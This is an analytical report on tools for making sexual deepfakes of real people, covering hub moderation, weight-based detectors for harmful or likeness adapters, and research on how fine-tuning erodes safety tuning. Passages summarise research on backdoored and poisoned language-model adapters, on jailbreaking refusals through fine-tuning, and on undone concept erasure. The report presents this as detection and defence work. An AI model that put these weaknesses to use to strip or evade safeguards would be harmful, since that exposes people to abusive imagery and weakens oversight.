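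Hugging Face had made no such change. 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of Civitai's deleted models there, many under generic names such as "Test model". Nothing on the models' pages indicated that they depicted real people. The reporter could identify them because Wagner and Cetinic had supplied a list of the deleted models' names, former web addresses and hashes.

The 5,000 archived models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. This is a minimum because the reporter relied on the archivists' records, and so would have missed models that other people uploaded independently, and because the archiving was still under way.

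### What a hash match catches and misses

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Civitai uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number for a file of any size. Exact copies always have the same hash, even if their names and uploaders differ, so a hub with a list of deleted models' hashes could check new uploads against it without opening the files or generating a picture.

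False matches between different files are not a practical concern. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gives the number of models on the hub as more than 3 million. If each had one file, comparing them with 50,000 listed hashes would produce this many accidental matches on average:

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 3{,}000{,}000}{2^{256}} \approx 10^{-66}$$

Removing a file from Hugging Face because it matches one that Civitai deleted can still be a mistake, since a match proves only that the two files are identical. Civitai deleted models simply for depicting real people, and Hugging Face has no rule against that. If Hugging Face had removed every match, it would have been enforcing Civitai's policy, even against adapters that people had made of themselves.

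Hash matching's bigger problem is that it misses adapters. Any change to a file gives it a different hash, even if the adapter works as before. Hash matching also can't recognise an adapter that was never on the list, such as a new one of the same person. It can slow mass re-uploads of exact copies, but finding altered or new adapters would require another method, such as examining the weights.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

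Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", any sexual content involving minors, and content that violates someone's privacy, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the company's terms. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the company's policy.

This makes the policy harder to apply to an adapter than Civitai's. A moderator who opens a page with a generic name and no sample pictures sees nothing sexual, and the file can't show whether the person consented. Other hubs' rules require different evidence:

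| Hub | Rule | What a moderator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | No models or images of real people | The file depicts a real person |
| Tensor.Art | Restrictions on models of celebrities, announced as temporary in July 2025 | The file depicts a celebrity |
| Hugging Face | No sexual content without explicit consent | The content is sexual and the person did not agree |
| GitHub | No projects designed for or promoting NCII | The project's purpose |

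GitHub judges a project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. This can work well when people advertise what a tool is for, but when they don't, it has the same weakness as Hugging Face's rule.

Hugging Face could arguably have applied its own rules more broadly. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes an approach to consent that includes how "people's identities and expressions are represented". The company had already removed singing voice models of one head of state, and a co-founder said impersonation without consent broke the terms of use. But 404 Media found that similar models of another head of state were still available. If the company had treated the adapters from Civitai as impersonation, it wouldn't have needed to show that they were sexual.

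### What Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the re-uploads. About a week later, the AI news site Transformer found dozens of models whose filenames openly described a sexual purpose, and a model for making sexual content of an actress who looked like a teenager. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify prohibited content and asked people to report it through the site or by email.

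Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses. By July 24, the company had removed only some of the models and hadn't banned the prolific uploaders. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the material, so closing them could have had a large effect. Moderators also wouldn't have needed hashes or new technology to find models with explicit filenames.

Some of the files that reporters found on Hugging Face in July predated Civitai's ban, which had made an existing problem more visible. The model of the teenage-looking actress had been there for almost five months, so someone uploaded it before Civitai changed its rules in either April or May. Hawkins and colleagues had also found 197 likeness models on Hugging Face before the ban.

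Progress over the next year was slow. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the model of the actress was gone and that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from the accounts identified earlier, though most of those accounts still existed. Another user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of prominent people in and around politics. None had an age restriction, and the filenames showed that the user had designed them for a base model used mainly for pornography.

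These reports are good evidence that Hugging Face left obvious violations online, but they can't show how much it removed overall, because reporters searching for prohibited models wouldn't have found those that moderators had already deleted.

### An independent check of Hugging Face

The most systematic outside check covers a different part of the site, Spaces, which are small web apps that people build and run on Hugging Face, often to demonstrate a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited them in *Unmoderated by Design* for AI Forensics, a European research group. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 tasks and used a language model to look for safeguards in the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these apps checked their output, and none checked users' prompts or pictures. The review could have missed safeguards that ran outside the apps' code.

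The researchers then tested nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces. They gave each an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and one simple instruction to undress the person, and seven complied.

To see what people asked for, the researchers published their own editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. They collected 1,081 unique requests in a week. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use. However, the share could be too high if people with sexual requests were more likely to reword them and try again after getting an error.

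Only about 39 of the requests (3.6%) involved recognisable people. This fits the earlier evidence that image editors matter more for private people and shared adapters more for celebrities. Removing every likeness adapter would therefore not have affected most of these requests.

The audit drew official attention. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked how many tools Hugging Face had removed and how people could report tools used to make intimate images of them. She requested a reply by August 20.

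Hassan also asked about Hugging Face's reported statements to *WIRED* that there was a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, and that the company couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. On August 5, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The prototype is evidence that Hugging Face could screen Spaces before recommending them to visitors, even if it can't inspect every request. It doesn't establish that the company could screen adapters in the same way, because many people download an adapter and run it elsewhere.

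Hugging Face's written rules give it enough power to act, since they allow it to remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas's May 2026 record of the policy. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse, but that duty concerns child sexual exploitation and terrorist material, so it doesn't clearly cover sexual images of adults.

### Civitai after the ban

Civitai found other ways to accept payment. Decrypt's *Civitai Turns to Crypto After Credit Card Processor Ban* reports that the site began accepting eight cryptocurrencies for Buzz. It later turned Civitai Green, a view of the site that filtered out sexual content, into a separate service with its own currency. Civitai announced that users could buy that currency by card through Stripe, a large payment company.

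In April 2026, Civitai separated its content further by making its main site safe-for-work and moving mature content to a second site, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, which attributes the change largely to payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, describes the second site as accepting only cryptocurrency. The 2025 ban covers real people at every rating, so a separate site for adult content doesn't by itself make likeness adapters acceptable again.

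In April 2024, Civitai also joined Safety by Design, a child-safety initiative led by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. It promised to publish updates every three months (Business Wire). One principle in Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) is to "prevent our services from scaling access to harmful tools", which applies directly to a hub that hosts adapters. Civitai still allowed adapters of real adults for its first 13 months in the initiative.

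In its summary of the initiative's first year, Thorn reports that companies removed "hundreds of models" built to create child abuse imagery. The total combines several companies, so we can't tell from it how many Civitai blocked. It is still a substantial number for this kind of model, given that IWF analysts found 202 on one offender forum.

Thorn collects this information by surveying each company about its actions and results. This gives outsiders more evidence than a promise alone, but it isn't an independent audit. The number of blocked models doesn't measure how well a hub catches prohibited ones. If Civitai blocked 100 models in one year and 200 in the next, its detection might have improved, or people might have tried to upload twice as many. An auditor would need to submit harmless test files or inspect a random sample of accepted uploads to estimate how many prohibited models got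 through.

### Did the bans reduce use or only move files?

People who made NCII could get around Civitai's ban by using adapters they already had, and the adapters' creators could upload their files to other sites. Maiberg predicted that the ban would not slow people down for long. The re-uploads support this prediction, as does the forum that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026, where users still linked to hundreds of sexual adapters of specific people.

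But the copied files lost the search tools, sample pictures and download counts that had helped visitors find them on Civitai. Anyone searching Hugging Face by name would have missed the re-uploads with generic titles, although experienced users had other ways to find them. One prolific creator of nonconsensual content told a Telegram group that the removals had a real effect on them.

The available figures are incomplete:

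| Measure | Before Civitai's ban | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness models on Civitai | About 34,000 in January 2025 | At least 50,000 deleted |
| Copies of those models on Hugging Face | Not counted | More than 5,000 by July 2025 |
| Downloads | 14.9 million from November 2022 | No comparable total |
| Search by the person's name | Usually worked | Missed re-uploads with generic names |

The old total of 14.9 million downloads, spread over the 26 months from November 2022 to December 2024, comes to about 573,000 a month. To match that, 5,000 re-uploaded models would need to average about 115 downloads a month each. Hawkins and colleagues counted a model on Hugging Face as being in regular use if it had just 10. An average of 115 is possible if people saved the most popular adapters first, but it seems unlikely for thousands of files with names such as "Test model".

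The bans therefore probably reduced downloads, especially by casual visitors. It is much less certain that they reduced the number of abusive images by a similar amount, because downloads are only a rough measure of use, and people who can't find an adapter can switch to an image editor that needs only one photo of the person.

Better data could settle the first question. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be monthly downloads of likeness adapters across all hubs before and after the ban. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the same figures for adapters of fictional characters, which the ban didn't cover. The ratio

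$$R = \frac{L_1/L_0}{C_1/C_0}$$

would be close to 1 if people had simply moved to other hubs, and well below 1 if the ban had reduced downloads overall. Suppose that likeness downloads fell from 600,000 a month to 150,000, while downloads of fictional characters fell from 1 million to 800,000. $R$ would be 0.25 divided by 0.8, or about 0.31, which suggests that the ban cut likeness downloads by 69%.

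Including adapters of fictional characters helps to separate the effect of the ban from the effects of other changes at Civitai, such as the loss of card payments. The comparison would be less reliable if people downloaded these adapters because they could no longer find ones of real people. It also requires the hubs to count downloads in the same way, which they did not do before the ban.

Hugging Face could show how often people still download the deleted adapters from its site by matching its files against the list of hashes from deleted adapters and publishing the combined monthly downloads of the matches, without naming anyone. To learn whether abuse fell, researchers would need regular samples of new images from the same forums before and after the ban, including images made with other tools.

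### Payment companies as regulators

Payment companies achieved in weeks what years of reporting and Civitai's own rules had not. They didn't need to prove that a particular adapter had harmed someone, or wait for a legislature to act. They could also influence several hubs at once, as the changes at Civitai and Tensor.Art suggest. Hawkins and colleagues welcomed Civitai's decision as in line with their recommendations.

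But pressure from payment companies is a poor way to make rules. Civitai did not name the processor that cut it off, so the public could not compare the processor's demands with a published standard. People who lost a harmless adapter, including anyone who had made one of their own face, had no obvious way to appeal to a payment company. The April restrictions also grouped adapters of real people with fictional scenes of hypnosis and bodily fluids, which may be distasteful but don't require a victim.

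Pressure from payment processors has also affected games. *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* describes how Steam, an online games shop, changed its policy and many games with incest themes disappeared. The reporter couldn't establish whether Steam's owner or the developers had removed them. When a company changes its catalogue to satisfy a private partner, outsiders may not be able to tell who made a decision or why.

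Pressure from payment companies is also an unreliable incentive. Civitai restricted its content in April and early May but still lost card payments. Once a site has switched to cryptocurrency, a card company has little left to threaten it with, although losing ordinary customers can still be costly.

Hugging Face is less exposed to this pressure. More than 200,000 companies use it, according to Huang, and it doesn't depend on individuals buying credits to make pictures. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to models from every developer. With that backing, Hugging Face would be much less vulnerable to a card processor's demands than Civitai was. Stricter rules are therefore more likely to come from its owner, its business customers or the law.

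## Experiments on recognising an adapter's purpose from its weights

Software can often identify what kind of images an adapter is meant to generate by examining its weights, without relying on its description or generating an image. In small tests, one method identified every adapter made to generate CSAM. Rules about likenesses are much harder to enforce this way because they depend on who the person is and whether they consented.

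### Why hubs want to look inside the file

Hash matching finds only exact copies of files that a hub has already listed. For everything else, moderators depend mainly on what uploaders write. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected the metadata of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger word. Some of the others listed a string that revealed nothing about the subject.

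A moderator could instead load the adapter, try some prompts and look at the pictures. But without the trigger word, finding a prompt that brings out the subject can take hundreds of attempts, and software that recognises faces in photographs makes more mistakes with generated images. Yuan and colleagues tried six automated versions of this approach on adapters of 50 celebrities, which they had trained themselves. The best version was right 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and took 19 minutes to check an adapter for one person.

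Researchers can't generate test pictures to check whether an adapter produces CSAM. Zewe notes in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that US law prohibits anyone from generating CSAM for any reason, and that repeatedly viewing such images can harm reviewers.

### Gaussian probing

In April 2026, a team led by Vinith Suriyakumar at MIT published a method called Gaussian probing. The name comes from the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution that supplies its random numbers. Gaussian probing starts from random noise, as image generation does, but never produces a picture:

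1. Software loads the adapter onto its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
2. While the model processes the noise over 30 steps, the software records the activity inside a few chosen layers as a long list of numbers.
3. It repeats this with fresh noise, up to 512 times in the CSAM tests, and averages the lists.
4. A simple classifier compares the average with those of adapters whose purpose is already known, and assigns the new adapter to a category.

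If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the noise inputs and $h(z_i)$ is the activity that each one causes, the adapter's fingerprint is

$$\hat{\Psi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h(z_i)$$

Each noise input causes some accidental activity of its own. Averaging across inputs cancels much of this activity and leaves the pattern that comes from the model and its adapter.

The MIT team tested the method on three base models, using about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai and a much smaller number of CSAM adapters. The classifier caught every CSAM adapter. Zewe describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but accuracy also depends on the number of false alarms, and the samples were small.

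A detector that misses a fraction $p$ of harmful adapters will still catch all $n$ in a test with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | Up to about 15% |
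| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | Up to about 8% |
| Flux.1-dev | 74 | 0 | Up to about 4% |

Even these limits may be too optimistic, because the formula treats every adapter as an independent example. If a few offenders made most of the adapters in the test, the files could share training settings that make them easier to recognise. Outsiders can't check this because the MIT team withheld all details of where the files came from, for sound security reasons.

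The false positive rate, the share of harmless adapters that the classifier wrongly flags, is less clear because the paper's figures conflict. In the main text, the rates are highest for Flux, where the classifier labelled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of adult ones as CSAM. A caption gives 2–4% for adult adapters, and under 1% for ordinary adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models. If 1.90% was the highest rate for adult adapters, 4% can't also be right. The two categories may have been swapped.

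It matters which version is correct. The team suspects that some of the flagged adult adapters were trained on CSAM, so those wouldn't be false alarms. A flagged ordinary adapter is almost certainly a mistake, and a hub may host a great many ordinary adapters. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 1% to 4% is a sensible working range.

A detector can also score well by recognising training settings instead of content, because people who make sexual adapters tend to use different settings from people who make ordinary ones. The MIT team found that a classifier working directly from the raw weights partly relied on these differences and became much less accurate once the team removed them. Gaussian probing remained accurate, which is a good reason to prefer it for files from strangers, who can choose their own settings.

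Zewe reports that the team presented the work at a conference workshop, sees hubs and police as likely users, and plans to test it on a larger set of adapters.

### Reading the strongest change in the weights

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published a method that takes less compute and doesn't run the image model. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra.

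An adapter's correction to one layer usually contains several pairs of a cue and the push that it triggers. Singular value decomposition separates them and ranks them by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each $v$ is a cue, each $u$ is the direction of the push that goes with it, and each $\sigma$ is the strength of the pair, with the largest first. The leading left singular vector, $u_1$, is therefore the direction in which the adapter can push hardest. A very small correction shows the idea:

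$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both columns are multiples of (3, 4), so the correction can only move the output along that line, whatever the layer's input. Scaled to length 1, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which is $u_1$. An adapter for a face has to push the output towards that face, so $u_1$ is a reasonable place to look for the adapter's subject.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues took $u_1$ from 16 matrices in each adapter, joined the results into a list of 12,480 numbers, and trained simple classifiers on these lists. Reading a new adapter takes only ordinary arithmetic and doesn't need a graphics processor.

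The researchers trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of adults, youths and children, using apparent age as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. They did not use any CSAM adapters. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.993. The team had varied the training settings at random, and in a related check, classifiers could not predict those settings from $u_1$.

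All the faces came from one dataset, so the classifier couldn't separate adults from children by recognising two different sources of pictures. But the 0.993 doesn't measure how well it would recognise age in pictures from elsewhere, which matters on a hub because nearly every uploader has a different set of pictures. A similar experiment with birds suggests it might do worse. When a classifier was trained on birds from one dataset and tested on birds from another, its AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.96 when it was trained on both.

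The age classifier also gave no confident wrong answers on 627 adapters for subjects such as birds, scenes and textures. A hub would want this, since most uploads have nothing to do with age. It gave none on 100 adapters of people either, which Africa and colleagues also count as a success, but this result is harder to interpret because people have an apparent age. A classifier that recognised age in general might have confidently labelled many of these adapters "adult". Its average confidence was only 40%, compared with 33% for guessing among three categories. Unless each adapter mixed people of different ages, the low confidence could mean that the classifier works poorly outside its own dataset.

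The team then trained 60 adapters that revealed age only in response to a trigger word and otherwise looked harmless. The AUROC fell to 0.83, with the best result for children (0.96) and the worst for youths (0.68). The paper compares the 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, which is the chance of picking the right one of three categories. But chance for AUROC is 0.5, and the paper's own check with shuffled labels gave 0.50. The method still recovered much of the hidden information, though less than the paper's comparison suggests.

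Common changes to a file made little difference to the results. Africa and colleagues also tried two evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and withheld the details.

They compared their method with a basic version of Gaussian probing that recorded activity at only one point in the model:

| Task | Leading singular vector | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
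| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

On the last task, combining the two raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995, so they don't make all the same mistakes. Gaussian probing may work better than the table suggests, because the MIT team got better results in its CSAM tests by combining several layers.

To recognise a CSAM adapter, a hub would need evidence of sexual content as well as age. An age classifier alone could flag an adapter that a parent trained on their child's face to illustrate a bedtime story. Even with both kinds of evidence, testing a single file can't cover what two adapters do together.

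*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) applies the same general approach to language models. It describes a detector that uses only an adapter's weights to find hidden malicious behaviour. The detector perfectly separated harmless from poisoned adapters on three small language models. The researchers built these adapters for the test, so a hub's uploads would probably be harder to sort.

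### Searching for an undisclosed subject

A classifier can assign an adapter only to categories it was trained to recognise. SCOPE, which Qiu and colleagues published in October 2026, is for cases where a moderator doesn't know what an adapter depicts. It searches for the prompt that best brings out what the adapter learned.

The search uses the cues, $v_1$, $v_2$ and so on, instead of the pushes. If $z$ is the signal that a prompt sends into a layer, the strength of the adapter's response is

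$$\lVert \Delta W z\rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^{\top}z)^2$$

A prompt gets a large response if it matches the strongest cues and no response if it matches none. The model's text encoder, which converts words into numbers, supplies $z$, so SCOPE can score a prompt without making a picture. This lets it try a very large number of prompts.

It first collects words, word fragments and short phrases that match the cues well. It builds 48 prompts from these and improves them over 100 rounds by keeping the best, swapping parts between them and making random changes. The whole process runs three times and produces a shortlist.

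SCOPE generates pictures only after shortlisting prompts. It renders each shortlisted prompt five times with the adapter and five times without it, using the same starting noise. It drops prompts whose pictures vary more with the adapter than without it. From the rest, it chooses one whose pictures resemble those from the other prompts and differ from the base model's. A human reviewer receives the chosen prompt and its pictures.

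Qiu and colleagues assembled 164 adapters for testing. They took 48 from public hubs and trained the other 116, which covered 19 public figures and 10 invented people. They trained four adapters for each person, one for every combination of two base models and two kinds of trigger word.

To score a result, image-recognition software measures the cosine similarity between the pictures from SCOPE's prompt and reference pictures of the true subject. The score is 1 minus the average similarity, so 0 is a perfect match. On the main set of adapters, SCOPE averaged 0.114 overall and 0.078 for real people. The best competing method that also started with no information about the subject averaged 0.383. Another method, which was given example pictures of the subject, averaged 0.183.

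A further test measured whether the pictures matched the right subject rather than one other subject chosen for comparison. SCOPE's precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) were both 0.980. One false alarm and one miss among 51 adapters would produce these figures. Because the test compared each adapter with only one wrong subject, it can't show how often SCOPE would confuse one person with any of several thousand others.

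The result for real people may also overstate how well the search works. All 19 were public figures, whose names and faces the base models had probably encountered in training, and some of the best prompts contained pieces of the person's name. Invented people are a better stand-in for private individuals. Their average was 0.178 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.212 on the newer Stable Diffusion XL. With meaningless trigger words, these averages rose to 0.292 and 0.358. The paper treats anything up to 0.3 as a match, so the average on the newer model with meaningless trigger words was too high to count as one.

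SCOPE has to generate pictures, so a hub can't use it on suspected CSAM. Qiu and colleagues also warn that a failed search isn't evidence that an adapter is harmless.

### False alarms at the scale of a hub

Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which harmful adapters are fairly common. A hub that screens every upload will find them far rarer, and this changes what a flag means. Let $\pi$ be the share of uploads that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

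$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If a hub receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are harmful, a detector that catches all 100 but has a 1% false positive rate will also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless uploads.

| False positive rate | Harmful adapters flagged | Harmless adapters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 3,996 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
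| 0.1% | 100 | About 100 | 50% |

Both 1% and 4% fall within the range the MIT team reported. A hub that automatically deleted every flagged file would remove about 10 harmless adapters for each harmful one at 1%, and about 40 at 4%. It would also treat many innocent people as suspected makers of CSAM. Passing unchecked flags to a hotline would leave the hotline to sort out the errors, as happened when Amazon sent NCMEC more than a million reports, most of them mistaken.

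The same detector could be very useful for deciding what to review first. Without it, a moderator would have to examine about 1,000 uploads to find one harmful adapter. With it, at a 1% false positive rate, they would have to examine about 11. But the moderator can't check a suspected CSAM adapter by generating a picture, so the remaining evidence is the description, the account's other uploads and perhaps a second test.

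A second detector helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If two detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, only about 10 of the 99,900 harmless adapters would be flagged by both. If both detectors also caught every harmful adapter, more than 90% of the adapters flagged by both would be harmful. Real detectors share some errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the improvement that Africa and colleagues saw from combining methods suggests that a second detector would still be worthwhile.

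Hubs also need much larger tests on harmless files. To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to run it on about 3,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms. Those adapters should come from the hub itself, so that they include the unusual uploads on which the detector is likely to give unexpected results.

### From a category to a particular person

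Classifying an adapter as depicting a person isn't enough to justify removing it under a rule about likenesses, because the person may be the adapter's creator, an actor who signed a contract, someone who never agreed or someone who doesn't exist. A rule about CSAM doesn't have this problem, because all CSAM is prohibited and the classification alone justifies removal.

Even Civitai's blanket ban on real people depends on whether the person depicted exists, which may not be detectable from the weights. Photorealistic adapters of an invented woman and of a real one both push the model towards a consistent face. A classifier might learn to recognise adapters of a single realistic face, which would help a moderator decide which adapters to check, but someone would still have to compare the face with information from outside the file to find out whether the person exists.

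Yuan and colleagues developed Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA) for the narrower task of checking whether an adapter has learned one specified subject. It needs a few photographs of the subject, about ten in their tests, but no trigger word or generated pictures.

PAIA uses the same noise-prediction task that trains an image model. The hub adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a photograph of the person and has two models predict it, the base model alone and the base model with the adapter. If their predictions are $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, the difference in error is

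$$D = \lVert \epsilon_1 - \epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_0 - \epsilon\rVert^2$$

An adapter trained on a person should help more with photographs of that person than with other pictures, which makes $D$ unusually low for those photographs. PAIA calculates $D$ for 100 or more unrelated pictures at several noise levels, then checks whether the person's photographs have unusually low values by comparison. The full method also switches off part of the adapter at high noise levels, because the wording of the prompt would otherwise affect the result.

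PAIA had an accuracy of 93.97%, a precision of 94.74% and a recall of 93.10% on 174 celebrity adapters from Civitai. With each adapter tested against one correct and one incorrect subject, this works out at 12 misses and 9 false alarms. Many mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film.

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests that identity may be readable more directly from the weights. It treats adapters of different people as points in one mathematical space, so a hub could in principle look for the enrolled person whose point is nearest to a new upload. But the researchers made all their adapters with the same method, while uploads to a hub differ in rank, base model and the matrices they change, so the points may not be comparable.

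*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a way to test names instead of faces. Its "weight lens" takes the direction $d$ that represents a word in the base model and adds up how strongly the adapter's changes point that way across all layers:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{\ell} \lVert d^{\top}\Delta W_\ell\rVert^2$$

The researchers trained models to have hidden preferences, including for particular colours. The lens, which needed no labelled adapters to learn from, ranked the correct colour first in 14 of 15 cases. With a list of famous names, a hub might identify some celebrity adapters in the same way, although the colour experiment didn't test this. The approach is much less promising for private people, whose names have no particular associations in the base model.

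### What matching against enrolled faces would cost

A hub could try to block adapters of specific people by inviting anyone to submit photographs of their face and checking each uploaded adapter against the whole collection. PAIA is poorly suited to this because it checks one person at a time. The first check of an adapter takes about eight minutes, and checking each further person takes about 54 seconds.

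Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 individuals among the likeness adapters on Civitai. If all of them enrolled, checking one upload against all of them would take about five days of computer time. It would also produce about 426 false matches at the rate seen in the Civitai test, which was 9 in 174 checks. The rate would have to fall to about one in 820,000 for no more than 1% of uploads to produce any false match, assuming that errors are independent.

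Face recognition might be more practical. The hub could use a method such as SCOPE to find a revealing prompt, generate a few portraits, and compare them with the enrolled faces. Each comparison would be fast because face-recognition systems reduce a face to a short list of numbers. None of these studies tested this combination, and each step could introduce errors. The search might produce the wrong subject, the portraits might be poor likenesses, or the face might resemble someone else's in a large collection.

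Enrolment would also create a serious privacy risk. PAIA adds noise to photographs, so the hub would have to keep pictures of everyone enrolled. Face recognition could use only the lists of numbers, but those still identify people, who can't change their faces after a leak. The collection would be especially sensitive because many people would enrol out of fear that someone was making sexual images of them. The company holding it might also have hosted the adapters.

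The protection would be uneven as well. A famous actor's agent could arrange enrolment, while a student whose classmate trains an adapter may never have heard of the hub. People who enrol would also have to trust that nobody would use the collection for another purpose, such as identifying strangers.

Checking only after a complaint would reduce these risks. Someone who suspected that a hub was hosting an adapter of them could supply a few photographs, and the hub could delete them after the search. The hub would still need to narrow the search. Comparing one person with all 34,000 or so likeness adapters that Civitai held in January 2025 would take about 21 days of computer time, even if the hub had already run the unrelated pictures, and would produce roughly 1,760 false matches. With a shortlist of 20 adapters, based on uploader, date or description, the search would take about 18 minutes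 and produce about one false match, which a person could check by eye.

*Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a related test for whether photographs of a person were in a model's training data. This test, too, requires pictures of that person. A positive result could strengthen a complaint by suggesting that the maker used the person's photographs, but the maker might have had permission.

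### Why no detector can find consent

Better detectors may reduce every error described so far, but no detector that examines only the weights can determine whether the person being imitated consented. An adapter made with permission can be identical to one made without it, so the detector must give both the same answer and will be wrong about one of them, however much data it was trained on.

Permission can also change after training. An actor might agree to an advertising campaign that ends in June, but the adapter's weights will not change when the campaign ends. To enforce those terms, a hub needs a record of what the person agreed to and a way for them to withdraw permission.

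## Experiments on whether safety tuning survives added adapters

Safety tuning is meant to make the base model resist harmful use, whereas detectors can only catch an adapter after someone has made it. In experiments, this resistance has often weakened after one round of ordinary fine-tuning. Open image models have little of it even before fine-tuning, so a person who loads a likeness adapter at home usually meets no refusal.

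### Four kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | What it changes | In open image models | Effect on a likeness adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The pictures a model learns from | Some models | The adapter can supply what the filter removed |
| Concept erasure | The weights, after training | Mostly research models | The adapter can bring the concept back |
| Trained refusal | The model's replies to harmful requests | Absent from ordinary image generators | None |
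| External filters | Prompts or finished pictures | Optional on a home computer | Works only where the filter is running |

The main safeguard in chat models is training them to decline harmful requests in words. A standard diffusion model cannot decline and turns every prompt into a picture, though the picture may match the prompt poorly. Refusals from closed image services usually come from a filter or a chat model placed in front of the image generator.

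Developers of open image models have relied more on filtering. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out training pictures that scored highly for sexual content, but *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers later found the model could still produce explicit images. Filtering out sexual pictures also doesn't stop a model from learning faces. One earlier team removed every picture of a person from its training data and then could not get the model to draw people at all, a limitation few users would want in a general image model.

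### Fine-tuning language models

The first warnings came from research on language models. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on as few as ten harmful examples could compromise its safeguards, and that even harmless examples could weaken its refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety the model loses.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a small version of Llama 3.2 and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Ten adapters trained on good answers complied with 11.2% of the instructions on average. Eight adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6%, and the rate rose with longer training. Six adapters trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied with 15.3%.

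These figures compare adapters with each other, so they show the effect of bad training data more clearly than the effect of adding an adapter. They also concern refusals, which image generators don't have. The nearest equivalent for an image model is concept erasure.

### Erased celebrities come back

In the most relevant test of concept erasure, *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They used face-recognition software to measure how often the model could still draw the erased celebrities.

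| Erasure method | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 56% | 97% |
| ESD | 14% | 95% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Four of the seven methods lost most of their effect, and a fifth, SDD, had never worked well. None of the fine-tuning pictures showed the erased people, so a user could cause the same failure by accident. The pictures did show celebrities, though, so the failure might be milder after training on landscapes.

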